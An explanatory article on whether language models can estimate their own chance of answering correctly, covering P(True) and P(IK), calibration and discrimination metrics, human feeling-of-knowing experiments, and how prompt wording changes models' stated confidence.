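# Do language models know whether they know the answer to a question?

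## What it means to know whether one knows, and how it is scored

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent answers that read much the same whether they are right or wrong. Since 2022 researchers have been testing whether these models can estimate their own chances of being right, meaning whether some number taken from the model is high on the questions it gets right and low on the ones it gets wrong. With a good estimate, a system could decline to answer, look something up, or pass the question to a stronger model when its chances are low.

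Several of these studies use TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. One question is which thick, watery substance fills the eye between the lens and the retina. The answer is the vitreous humour. A tempting wrong answer is the aqueous humour, which sits in front of the lens.

An experimenter can ask a model to judge either a proposed answer or its own ability to answer. In the first case, the model sees a question with a proposed answer, say "aqueous humour", and estimates how likely that answer is to be correct. In the second, it sees only the question and estimates how likely it is to answer correctly. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, named these probabilities P(True) and P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". P(True) is a retrospective judgment, since the answer already exists, and P(IK) is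 a prospective one.

P(True) is the probability that a proposed answer is correct, which does not depend on who proposed it. A language model usually has no explicit way to tell its own earlier words from words that somebody else put in front of it. P(IK) is the probability that the model itself can answer the question, so its correct value can differ between two models facing the same question. Asking for P(IK) before showing a candidate answer also matters because a model may be able to check an answer that it could not have produced. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, ask for confidence before the answer for this reason.

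Here, "know" means that the model tends to produce the correct answer, and it implies nothing about experience. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) borrow a term from psychology, where a feeling of knowing is a person's judgment that they know something they have not yet recalled. They add the word "functional" to show that they are not making a claim about experience either.

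### Where the numbers come from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position, then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_k$ is the score of token $k$ and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. To write an answer, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. At temperature 1 the division changes nothing, so the draws follow the model's own probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 concentrates them on the most probable tokens (Davis 2022, *Confident AI*). If "vitreous" has 70% and "aqueous" 30% at temperature 1, the split becomes about 60 to 40 at temperature 2 and about 84 to 16 at temperature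 0.5. As the temperature approaches 0, the procedure becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

Repeated sampling at temperature 1 therefore shows how a model's answers to a question spread out. Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers per question and defined the ground-truth P(IK) as the share that were correct:

$$\text{ground-truth P(IK)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{answer } i \text{ is correct}]$$

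If 20 of the 30 answers are "vitreous humour", the correct answer, and 10 are "aqueous humour", the ground-truth P(IK) is 0.67, and a model with perfect self-knowledge would predict that value before answering.

Some studies measure success differently. Fu and colleagues count a question as answerable if the greedy answer is correct, so the eye question would score 1. Yax and colleagues use multiple-choice questions and take the probability the model assigns to the correct option, without sampling. For the eye question, an estimate of 67% is exactly right by the 30-sample measure but a third too low by the greedy one, so figures from different studies often can't be compared directly. A model can also succeed by luck. Kadavath and colleagues credit the researcher Owain Evans with the example of a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100, which would succeed about three times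 in four by picking numbers at random.

The model's own estimate comes out of the same machinery. For P(True), the prompt offers "True" and "False" as lettered options and the experimenter reads the probability of the letter for "True". For the prospective judgment, Fu and colleagues ask "Can you answer this question correctly?" and compute

$$J = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

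The division discards the probability the model gave to all other words, which can be most of the total. In *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares successive training stages of the same models, the untuned versions of Google's Gemma 3 put only 18 to 32% of their probability on the two answer words. An experimenter can also ask the model to write out a percentage (verbalised confidence), or add a small extra output to the network and train it to predict success. Kadavath and colleagues used the extra output for P(IK).

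The "untuned" Gemma models are base models, trained only to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it further on example answers and reward the outputs that people prefer. This changes what the probabilities mean. A base model's probability is a forecast of how a text will continue, and training penalises bad forecasts. Rewards push probability towards whatever earned the reward, so 95% on an answer may come to mean little more than that the model nearly always gives it. Kadavath and colleagues worked almost entirely with base models and warned that their results might not carry over to tuned ones.

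### The scores

A set of probability estimates is calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the answers turn out right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Formally, with $\hat{P}$ for the confidence,

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

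No finite set of questions can test this for every possible $p$, so researchers sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $B_m$ is a bin, $\text{acc}$ is the share of correct answers in it and $\text{conf}$ is its average confidence. Zero is perfect.

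AUROC measures something else, called discrimination: whether the estimates separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct case has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. For $n_+$ correct cases with estimates $s_i$ and $n_-$ wrong cases with estimates $t_j$,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[s_i > t_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = t_j]\Bigr)$$

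AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", and Fleming and Lau (2014) explain it in *How to measure metacognition* as the area under a curve. Each point on the curve corresponds to a cutoff above which estimates count as "confident". The curve plots the share of right answers with estimates above the cutoff against the share of wrong answers with estimates above it. Guessing gives an area of 0.5, and perfect separation of right answers from wrong ones gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so halving every estimate doesn't change it.

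The Brier score mixes the two qualities. It is the mean squared gap between the estimate $p_i$ and the outcome $c_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - c_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and an estimate of 50% on every question scores 0.25. Papers now commonly report all three measures, as *Truth in Contrast* (2026) does for methods that sort true statements from false ones. *Truth in Contrast* also notes that if a method outputs only yes-or-no verdicts, ECE and the Brier score both equal the error rate and no longer measure calibration.

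### Ten questions, two models

Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get six right. Model X gives a 60% chance that its answer is correct on every question. Model Y gives 30% on the six it gets right and 10% on the four it gets wrong.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate on the six right answers | 60% | 30% |
| Estimate on the four wrong answers | 60% | 10% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.46 |
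| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.298 |

Model X's estimates all fall in one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so the gap is zero. Its AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie. Its Brier score is $(6 \times 0.4^2 + 4 \times 0.6^2)/10 = 0.24$.

For Model Y, the 30% bin has six questions, all answered correctly, so its gap is 0.7. The 10% bin has four questions, all answered wrongly, so its gap is 0.1. The calibration error is $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.46$. The right answer has the higher estimate in all 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so the AUROC is 1. The Brier score is $(6 \times 0.7^2 + 4 \times 0.1^2)/10 = 0.298$, which is worse than Model X's and worse than estimating 50% for every question.

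So ranking one's answers well and stating true probabilities are separate skills, and a model can be perfect at either one and useless at the other. The Brier score can be split up to show this. Group the questions by stated probability, let $a_g$ be the share correct in group $g$, and let $a$ be the overall accuracy:

$$B = \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}(p_g - a_g)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}(a_g - a)^2}_{\text{separation}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{fixed by accuracy}}$$

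Model X scores $0 - 0 + 0.24 = 0.24$. Model Y scores worse, at $0.298 - 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.298$. Its separation is the largest possible and lowers its score by 0.24, but its miscalibration raises the score by 0.298.

Which model is more useful depends on the task. Model Y is better for a system that must decide when to stay silent, because a cutoff at 20% lets through all six right answers and none of the wrong ones. With Model X, any cutoff would make the system answer everything or nothing. But a person who takes Model Y's 30% at face value will reject six right answers.

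Miscalibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. Someone with a set of questions whose answers are known can fit a curve that maps each raw estimate to a better one. Platt scaling, a common method, does this with just two adjustable numbers. A mapping that keeps the estimates in order can move Model Y's 30% towards 100% and its 10% towards 0 without changing the AUROC. Model X gives every question the same estimate, so the mapping only replaces one constant with another. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that Platt scaling removed most of the miscalibration in real models but, by construction, left discrimination unchanged. The questions used for fitting must come from the same distribution as later questions, an assumption Guo and colleagues state, so the curve may be wrong on a new subject.

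Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described a forecaster like Model X. He worked through ten forecasts of rain for the US Weather Bureau. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and he showed that a forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another would do best to forecast 0.3 every time. That scores 0.42 on his scale, which gives scores twice as large as the modern one. The actual forecasts did better, scoring 0.19. Psychologists make the same distinction when they study people's judgments of their own memory. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, a review of that research, gives the case of a person who believes they got 75% of a set of face-name pairs correct, and did. That person is calibrated but may still have no idea which pairs they got wrong.

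Calibration error depends on the choice of bins, and AUROC depends on how hard the task is. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions in each, while Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width. With only ten questions, the equal-number method puts one question in each bin and gives the perfectly calibrated Model X an error of 0.48. The difference between the methods shrinks with thousands of questions, but it does not always vanish. As for AUROC, Fleming and Lau note that the same person will seem better at judging their own answers on an easy task than on a hard one. They add that someone who guesses every answer on a two-choice test cannot tell the right answers from the wrong ones, because the right ones are right only by chance. A bigger model may therefore have a higher AUROC just because the questions are easier for it.

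### What might produce a good score

If a model's P(IK) has a high AUROC, it tends to be higher for questions the model will get right than for ones it will get wrong, but the AUROC doesn't show what P(IK) is responding to. Researchers have four main candidates, and much of the experimental work aims to distinguish them.

The model may base its estimate on its own state of knowledge. On the eye question, an internal signal would indicate whether the model can recall the link between the vitreous humour and that part of the eye. This would be privileged knowledge, meaning information about the model's own correctness that an outside observer of the same question lacks. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) explains that if such knowledge exists, a model should predict its own success better than a different model can.

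The estimate may instead reflect how hard the question is for anyone. A teacher can often guess which exam questions a class will miss without knowing anything about a particular pupil. Kadavath and colleagues raised this worry about their P(IK) in a footnote.

A model could also judge whether it knows an answer by how familiar the words in the question are. "Lens" and "retina" are more common in training text than the name of a minor Bolivian river. But recognising a name is different from recalling a fact about it, and a question about a very famous person can still ask for something that almost nobody has written down. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that a model could answer questions about its knowledge through a separate circuit, without introspecting on the recall itself.

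The last candidate is that the estimate reflects how settled the answer is, right or wrong. Yax and colleagues call this output consistency and define it, for a question with $M$ options, as

$$\text{Con} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's answer distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. Consistency is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly over the options and 1 when it puts everything on one. Give a model four options and let it put 97% on "aqueous humour" and 1% on each of the others, including the right one. Its consistency is about 0.88 and its accuracy is 0.01.

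All four candidates make the same prediction on most questions, since easy questions tend to use common words and get consistent, correct answers. Their predictions differ in unusual cases, such as an obscure fact that one model happened to see often in training, a famous name paired with an obscure detail, or a popular misconception that a model repeats every time.

It is also unclear how directly one must read one's own knowledge for that to count as self-knowledge. Fu and colleagues start from the work of the psychologist Asher Koriat, who argues that people infer their feeling of knowing from whatever cues come to mind, rather than reading it directly from memory. If he is right, a strict version of the self-knowledge explanation sets a standard for language models that people themselves can't meet.

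## Experiments on people: how we judge our own memory

Since the 1960s psychologists have argued over whether people judge what they know by detecting what is in their memory or by inferring it from clues. Researchers now ask the same question about language models. Suppose a student can't recall the capital of Chile but feels sure she would recognise it. She may have some way of detecting that her memory holds "Santiago", or she may infer that she would recognise the name because she knows a fair amount about South America. She will usually be right either way, so her accuracy doesn't show which explanation is correct. To find out, experiments have to separate the clues from the knowledge.

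### Hart's experiment

*Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) reports the first experiments on the feeling of knowing, one with 22 people and one with 16. Most later studies copied Hart's three-step procedure.

1. The person tries to answer general-information questions, such as "Which planet is the largest in our solar system?" The experimenter keeps the questions that the person fails.
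2. For each failed question, the person predicts whether they would recognise the answer if they saw it.
3. The person takes a multiple-choice test on the same questions. For the planet, the options were Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter.

The procedure uses only failed questions because asking someone who has just said "Jupiter" whether they know the answer reveals little. With the correctly answered questions removed, any accuracy in the predictions has to come from something other than successful recall. Hart found that the predictions were fairly accurate. He thought such a signal would be useful because memory is fallible, and it would let people stop searching for things they had never learned.

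Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, used a stricter procedure. They asked 32 students general-knowledge questions until each had missed 21. They then showed each student the missed questions three at a time and asked which answer the student was most likely to recognise, which gave a ranking of all 21. The students took a four-option test on nine of the questions and got about half right. For another nine, the experimenters flashed the answer on a screen for longer and longer until the student could read it. Students recognised more of the answers they had ranked highly, and needed slightly fewer flashes to read them. But the ranking predicted recognition only weakly, with a gamma correlation of 0.29.

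### Scoring the judgments

Gamma compares questions in pairs. Take every pair in which the person recognised one answer and missed the other, leaving out pairs with equal ratings. Let $C$ be the number of pairs in which the recognised answer had the higher rating and $D$ the number in which it had the lower one. Then

$$G = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Gamma is 1 if the ratings always put recognised answers above unrecognised ones, −1 if they always do the reverse, and 0 if they do no better than chance. Suppose a student ranks six missed questions by how likely she thinks she is to recognise the answer, and then recognises the answers to those she ranked first, second and fifth. There are nine pairs of a recognised and an unrecognised answer. She ranked the recognised answer higher in seven pairs and lower in two, so gamma is $(7-2)/9 = 0.56$.

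Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986), in *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance*, explain gamma more simply as a probability. Dividing gamma by two and adding 0.5 gives the probability that a person does better on the higher-ranked of two questions. A gamma of 0.29 therefore means a probability of about 65%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If no two ratings are equal, this probability equals the AUROC.

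A student who recognises two answers out of twenty can still have a gamma of 1 if she gave those two the highest ratings, so gamma helps separate how well she judges her own answers from how many she gets right. The separation is incomplete because, as Fleming and Lau pointed out, people tend to seem better at judging their own answers when the task is easy.

They describe a measure that corrects for this, called meta-d′. It builds on d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which measures how well someone tells two things apart, such as a screen with a faint light and a blank screen:

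$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of lights that the person reports, $F$ is the share of blank screens on which they report a light, and $z$ converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Someone with $H$ at 84% and $F$ at 16% has a d′ of about 2. Signal detection theory, the mathematics behind d′, also predicts how well an ideal judge with that d′ would separate their right answers from their wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal judge would need to separate them as well as the person's confidence ratings do. If meta-d′ is 1 and d′ is 2, the ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal judge with half the person's sensitivity. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′, 0.5 here, allows a fairer comparison between people who differ in skill at the task.

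The calculation requires a choice between two options. Feeling-of-knowing experiments instead begin when a person fails to recall the answer, so researchers have mostly used gamma for them.

### Monitoring and control

Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, placed these judgments in a general scheme that many psychologists adopted. They divide thinking into an object level, where a person learns and recalls things, and a meta level, which contains a model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, and control is the flow in the other direction. They compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it.

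A student revising for an exam does both when she judges that she doesn't know a date yet and keeps studying it. If she misjudges what she knows, she may stop too early or keep going too long. Nelson and a colleague told students to study each item until they were sure they would get everything right on the coming test, and the students then recalled 49% of the items. A question-answering system that searches the web only when its P(IK) is low has the same weakness, because it won't search when P(IK) is wrongly high.

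Nelson and Narens also distinguish retrospective judgments from several prospective ones. People can judge how hard something will be to learn, how well they have learned something they can currently recall, and whether they know something they can't recall. Scores on these three judgments correlate only weakly with one another, which suggests that people use somewhat different information for each. This is a good reason not to assume that a language model's P(True) and P(IK) rest on the same signal.

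The scheme does not require people to judge their own minds accurately. Nelson and Narens treat the errors in people's reports about themselves as worth studying in their own right, much as a specialist in optics studies the distortions of a telescope.

### A stored directory or a set of clues

Hart believed that people have an internal monitor that detects whether an item is in memory. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares this to looking for a file's name in a computer's disk directory to see whether the file exists, without opening it. On this view, a person first checks whether the item is in memory and then decides whether to search for it.

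Someone asked to name the tiny principality between France and Spain may wrongly say "Liechtenstein". On the directory view, if "Andorra" is in that person's memory, the directory should still list it, and the feeling of knowing should be high because of that entry. If people go by clues, the feeling should depend on whatever came to mind, right or wrong. Researchers have concentrated on two kinds of clue. Cue familiarity is how familiar the words of the question are. Accessibility is how much comes to mind when the person tries to answer, and how easily.

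Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, studied the fast judgment that people make before they search their memory. They had people practise two-digit arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27. Before answering each problem, people had 850 milliseconds to decide whether they could retrieve the answer or would have to calculate it, which was too little time to retrieve the answer first. With practice, people came to know more answers and chose "retrieve" more often. Reder and Ritter then varied how often people had met a complete problem separately from how often they had met its parts, and found that the choice to retrieve depended on how often they had met the parts. Someone who has multiplied 23 by 27 many times will find 23 + 27 familiar too, although that practice did not teach them the sum. The result may not apply to slower judgments, because people who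 must decide in under a second may have little besides familiarity to use.

Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but Not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, found a similar split between recall and the feeling of knowing without such a deadline. People learned pairs of words and later tried to recall the second word when shown the first. Some had already seen the first word in a separate task, where they rated how pleasant it was. This raised their feeling of knowing but did not improve their recall. Having people generate the second word during learning improved their recall but did not change their feeling of knowing. These results are hard to explain if the feeling comes from reading the stored answer.

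Koriat tested accessibility with material that has almost no meaning. Thirty students each saw 40 strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second apiece. After 18 seconds of naming ink colours, which kept them from rehearsing, they reported as many letters as they could. Each correct letter earned a point, but a single wrong letter forfeited the points for that string. They then rated their chance of picking the string out of eight, from 0 to 100, and took the test. The averages rose with the number of letters reported:

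| Letters reported | Average feeling of knowing | Strings recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9 | 11.6% |
| 1 | 20.8 | 53.2% |
| 2 | 40.1 | 51.2% |
| 3 | 63.7 | 69.7% |
| 4 | 87.6 | 90.0% |

The letters counted here include wrong ones. When Koriat compared sets of trials with the same number of correct letters, the feeling of knowing was stronger in 19 of 20 comparisons for the trials with more wrong letters. Recognition was mostly worse on those trials. Two students each had a trial on which they reported the entire previous string, getting every letter wrong, and their ratings on those two trials averaged 90.

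The ratings were nevertheless good predictors. Gamma averaged 0.55, and 28 of the 30 students had a positive one. Koriat's explanation is that 88.8% of the reported letters were correct, so a person who went by how much came to mind would usually be right. The same applies to ordinary questions if a person says "I know it" whenever any answer comes to mind. If answers come to mind for 50 questions and 45 are right, the rule is correct nine times in ten. If the questions tend to bring wrong answers to mind, and 40 of the 50 are wrong, the rule is correct one time in five, even though the person's insight hasn't changed.

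The scoring rule penalized wrong letters, so students would have reported only letters they already trusted. The number of letters therefore partly reflects confidence, which weakens the case that quantity alone raised the ratings. This doesn't help the directory view much, since students also trusted wrong letters enough to raise their ratings. Koriat (1995) then studied questions for which the answers that come to mind are mostly wrong. The feeling of knowing was still high when a lot came to mind, but it either did not predict recognition or was higher when recognition was worse.

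Koriat also criticised the usual method of asking for a feeling of knowing only after a wrong answer. Someone who says "Liechtenstein" and is then asked how likely they are to recognise the right answer can tell that Liechtenstein is wrong, and can use that in their judgment. Koriat asked for the judgment after every string, whether the answer was right or wrong.

Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, propose that cue familiarity and accessibility both affect the feeling of knowing, with familiarity acting first. If the question seems familiar enough, the person searches memory further, and what they find then shapes the feeling. Otherwise they stop early, and accessibility has little effect.

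### A person's own judgment against the crowd's record

If people can read their own memories, their predictions about themselves should be more accurate than predictions based on other people. Nelson and colleagues tested this with 168 students, who ranked the questions they had missed and later took one of four kinds of memory test. The researchers compared the accuracy of three predictors of each student's results, measuring each with gamma.

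| Predictor of a student's result | Gamma |
|---|---|
| Share of other people who had recalled the answer | 0.38 |
| The student's own feeling of knowing | 0.28 |
| Feeling of knowing of other people who had missed the question | 0.12 |

A table of how hard each question is for people in general predicted the students' results better than the students did. Noise in the students' judgments is not a good explanation, because they repeated 83% of their choices when asked again. Their judgments also matched other people's judgments (0.41) better than they matched their own later results. People seem to rely on the same clues, including misleading ones.

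But when Nelson and colleagues compared questions of about the same difficulty, gamma was 0.34 for the student's own feeling and 0.08 for the difficulty table, which is no better than guessing. The students knew some things about themselves that the table didn't include, such as whether they had taken a geography course, but they gave too little weight to how hard the question was for everyone.

The same study separates two meanings of privileged access. A person may know something about themselves that others happen not to know, such as which courses they took, or something that others could never know, such as how their pain feels. The experiment concerns only the first, and so does the question of whether a language model has privileged knowledge. The result also complicates any test that compares a model's estimate with an outsider's, because the model could do worse than the outsider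 over a whole set of questions and still have information about itself that the outsider lacks. Only a comparison among equally hard questions would reveal that information.

### Confidence that follows consistency

People's confidence in answers they have already given shows a related pattern. In earlier work that Koriat describes, people matched pairs of opposites in English to pairs of opposites in unrelated foreign languages and rated how sure they were. Higher ratings went with the match that most people chose, whether or not it was correct.

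Koriat later explained findings of this kind with his self-consistency model. In this model, a person choosing between two answers draws a handful of considerations from memory, picks the answer that most of them favour, and feels more confident the more the considerations agree. People with similar experience draw on much the same considerations, so they will be more confident when they choose the popular answer, whether or not it is true, than when they choose the other one.

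Caziot and Mamassian (2021), in *Perceptual Confidence Judgments Reflect Self-Consistency*, found something similar in vision. One experiment biased what people reported seeing by having them first adapt to a stimulus, which distorts how the next one looks. The other did so by making some stimuli more common than others. People's confidence shifted along with their biased reports. They could tell which of their perceptions were clear and which were doubtful, but not that they were biased. They probably could not have done better, since they had no other view of the stimulus to check against. Caziot and Mamassian conclude that confidence reflects how reliably a person would give the same answer again. In a language model, the closest equivalent is the output consistency that Yax and colleagues measured.

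Ease can also make people overconfident. The *Metacognition* entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that people often remember or perceive something correctly when it is easy to process, but that when they reason in a hurry, they overlook relevant details and take the ease of their own answers as a sign that they are right.

### What carries over to language models

The clue-based account applies to any system that stores information, retrieves it imperfectly, and produces signals that tend to go with correct answers, and a language model is such a system. If a model's self-estimates work the way people's seem to, they should be accurate on ordinary question sets and too high on misleading questions, such as those that invite a popular misconception. If the estimates instead come directly from the model's stored knowledge, they should be accurate on the misleading questions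 too. Later researchers have looked inside models for signals that a name is familiar, which would be the counterpart of cue familiarity in people.

The comparison between models and people is weakest on retrieval. In Hart's procedure, a person tries to recall the answer, fails, and then judges whether they know it. A model that gives a P(IK) has made no separate attempt to recall the answer, although some of the computation that would produce it may already have happened by the end of the question. This is closest to the split-second choice people make in Reder and Ritter's experiments. Koriat's account, in which people judge from the partial information a failed search brings up, applies better when a model writes out possible answers before judging them.

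In the clue-based account, people learn that they don't know an answer by drawing a blank. A language model continues the text whatever the question, so it nearly always produces an answer. Its uncertainty has to appear in how it spreads probability over possible answers, or in some internal signal, so a procedure that looks at only one sampled answer will miss it.

People who can't recall a name often say they feel close to remembering it. Gamma and meta-d′ do not measure that feeling, even in people, so a language model could match a person's score on either one whether or not it has a similar feeling.

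## Prompting experiments: how the form of the question changes the self-assessment

The easiest way to test a model's self-knowledge is to ask it. In a prompting experiment, the researcher changes only the prompt, not the model, so any change in the self-assessment comes from the prompt's wording or layout. The effects of wording and layout are large enough that the same model can look well calibrated in one experiment and badly calibrated in another.

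### Letters instead of words

Kadavath and colleagues started with multiple-choice questions, in a layout like this:

```
Question: What fills the eye between the lens and the retina?
Choices:
 (A) aqueous humour
 (B) vitreous humour
 (C) tears
Answer:
```

The next token should be a letter, so the researchers read the probability that the model gives to each letter. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), was well calibrated on BIG Bench, a large public collection of tests, and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions.

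BIG Bench's default layout lists the same options without letters, so the model has to write out its choice, and calibration was worse in that layout. One reason is that an answer can take many forms. Suppose a model puts 40% on "vitreous humour", 20% on "the vitreous", 15% on "vitreous body" and 25% on "aqueous humour". That is 75% on the right substance, but a researcher who looks up "vitreous humour" will find only 40%. Long answers also lose probability, because a string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. An answer of five tokens at 90% each gets 59%. Labelling the options with letters avoids both problems, because a single token then stands for every form of an answer.

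Calibration improved further when the prompt opened with five solved questions from the same test. These examples show the model what the answers look like, though they can't supply the fact that a new question asks for. When the model judged its own answers, extra examples improved calibration much more than AUROC, so they seem to work a little like Platt scaling.

### "None of the above"

A model that sees a list of answers only has to compare them. To test whether it could also judge each answer on its own, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of every question with "none of the above". On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, accuracy fell sharply and calibration for the last option became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and neither 5 nor 20 examples in the prompt fixed this.

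If we replace "vitreous humour" with "none of the above" in the eye question, aqueous humour is still a better answer than tears, so a model that only compares substances will pick it. To answer correctly, the model has to give aqueous humour a low rating independently of the other substances. If models can't do this, that casts doubt on their self-knowledge, because "none of these is right" is similar to "I don't know the answer".

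But the model may give the phrase a low probability whatever the question, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The replacement also leaves some questions without a clear answer, such as those that ask for the best of several options, although Kadavath and colleagues thought it made sense for the vast majority of MMLU questions.

### True or false

Asking about one answer at a time also requires a judgment on that answer alone, without the awkward phrase "none of the above." Kadavath and colleagues showed models each multiple-choice question twice, once with the correct answer and once with a randomly chosen wrong option, and asked whether the proposed answer was true or false. The largest model was well calibrated on BIG Bench, apart from some overconfidence near 0 and 100%. This makes it less likely that the model failed on "none of the above" because it could only compare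 options. But the test was fairly undemanding, since random wrong options can be easy to reject, and the same models had more trouble judging answers they had produced themselves.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, used wrong answers that were harder to detect. They gave five open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters and post-training, an answer to a question and had the model write the probability that it was correct. The models gave an average probability of 0.18 to the right answer to some other question, so they could detect answers of the wrong kind. They were much worse at detecting plausible mistakes. On average, they rated the correct answer only 0.056 higher than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. They rated the correct answer lower in 22% of the pairs and the two answers equally in 46%. If ties count as half, picking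 the answer with the higher probability would be right about 55% of the time.

The models' confidence depended more on how a correct answer was written than on whether an answer was right or plausibly wrong. TriviaQA accepts several forms of each answer, and the models were 0.114 more confident in the main form than in the first listed alternative, about twice the gap between right and plausibly wrong answers. These results don't show that models have become worse at judging answers since 2022, because Kim and Kang's models were smaller and had gone through post-training, the wrong answers were harder, and the models gave their confidence as a written number instead of a token probability.

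### Four ways to get a number

Researchers measure a model's confidence using the probabilities it assigns to lettered options or to "True", the confidence it states, and the agreement among its sampled answers. To measure agreement, they sample several answers to the same question and calculate the share that agree with the most common one.

Researchers have disagreed longest about verbalised confidence. Kadavath and colleagues describe *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) as training models to state their confidence on arithmetic problems. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues asked the model, without such training, for its best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess was correct. According to Kim and Kang's review, Tian and colleagues found these stated probabilities better calibrated than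 probabilities derived from sampling the model, whereas Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) found agreement among samples better than stated confidence. A third group found token probabilities better on less common questions. *Position* (2026) cites Xiong and colleagues for the now common finding that models are systematically overconfident.

Newer comparisons haven't found a best method either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares agreement among samples, stated confidence and P(True) on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, using 50 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness (0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True)), but stated confidence gave fewer errors when the model first answered the questions it was most confident about. With only 50 questions, all these differences could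 be noise. On 50 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the model gave a readable confidence for only three, and its stated confidence hardly varied, averaging 0.92.

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares a true/false check with scores based on how probable the model finds the text of each option, using school science questions from ARC-Challenge. With Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the true/false check had a Brier score (where lower is better) of 0.20 to 0.21, depending on the prompt, against 0.23 and 0.27 for the two text-based scores. The check also beat the text-based scores with an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, but its Brier score there was 0.36 to 0.37, worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would have scored.

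Part of the trouble with a stated number is that the model writes only one. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a way to recover more. The researchers fix the text up to "0." and read the probability $P(d)$ of each digit that could come next:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right)$$

Adding 0.05 moves each digit to the middle of its range, so a 9 counts as 0.95. If a model assigns 60% probability to the digit 9 and 40% to the digit 5, greedy decoding will print a confidence in the nineties, while the formula gives $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.55 = 0.79$.

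### When the wording reverses the result

Studies that compare stated confidence with token probabilities usually change several things at once, including the answers themselves. In their main experiment, Kim and Kang kept the answers and stated probabilities fixed. For each of the 20 combinations of their five models and four sets of questions, they took the answers and stated probabilities that the model gave to Tian and colleagues' prompt. They then scored the same answers by the geometric mean of their token probabilities. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores $\sqrt{0.36} = 0.6$.

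When they read those probabilities, they changed only the text before the answer, which was just the question in one condition and the prompt that had produced the answer in another.

| Measure (average over 20 combinations) | Token score after the bare question | Token score after the original prompt | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.568 | 0.757 | 0.702 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.309 | 0.308 | 0.433 |

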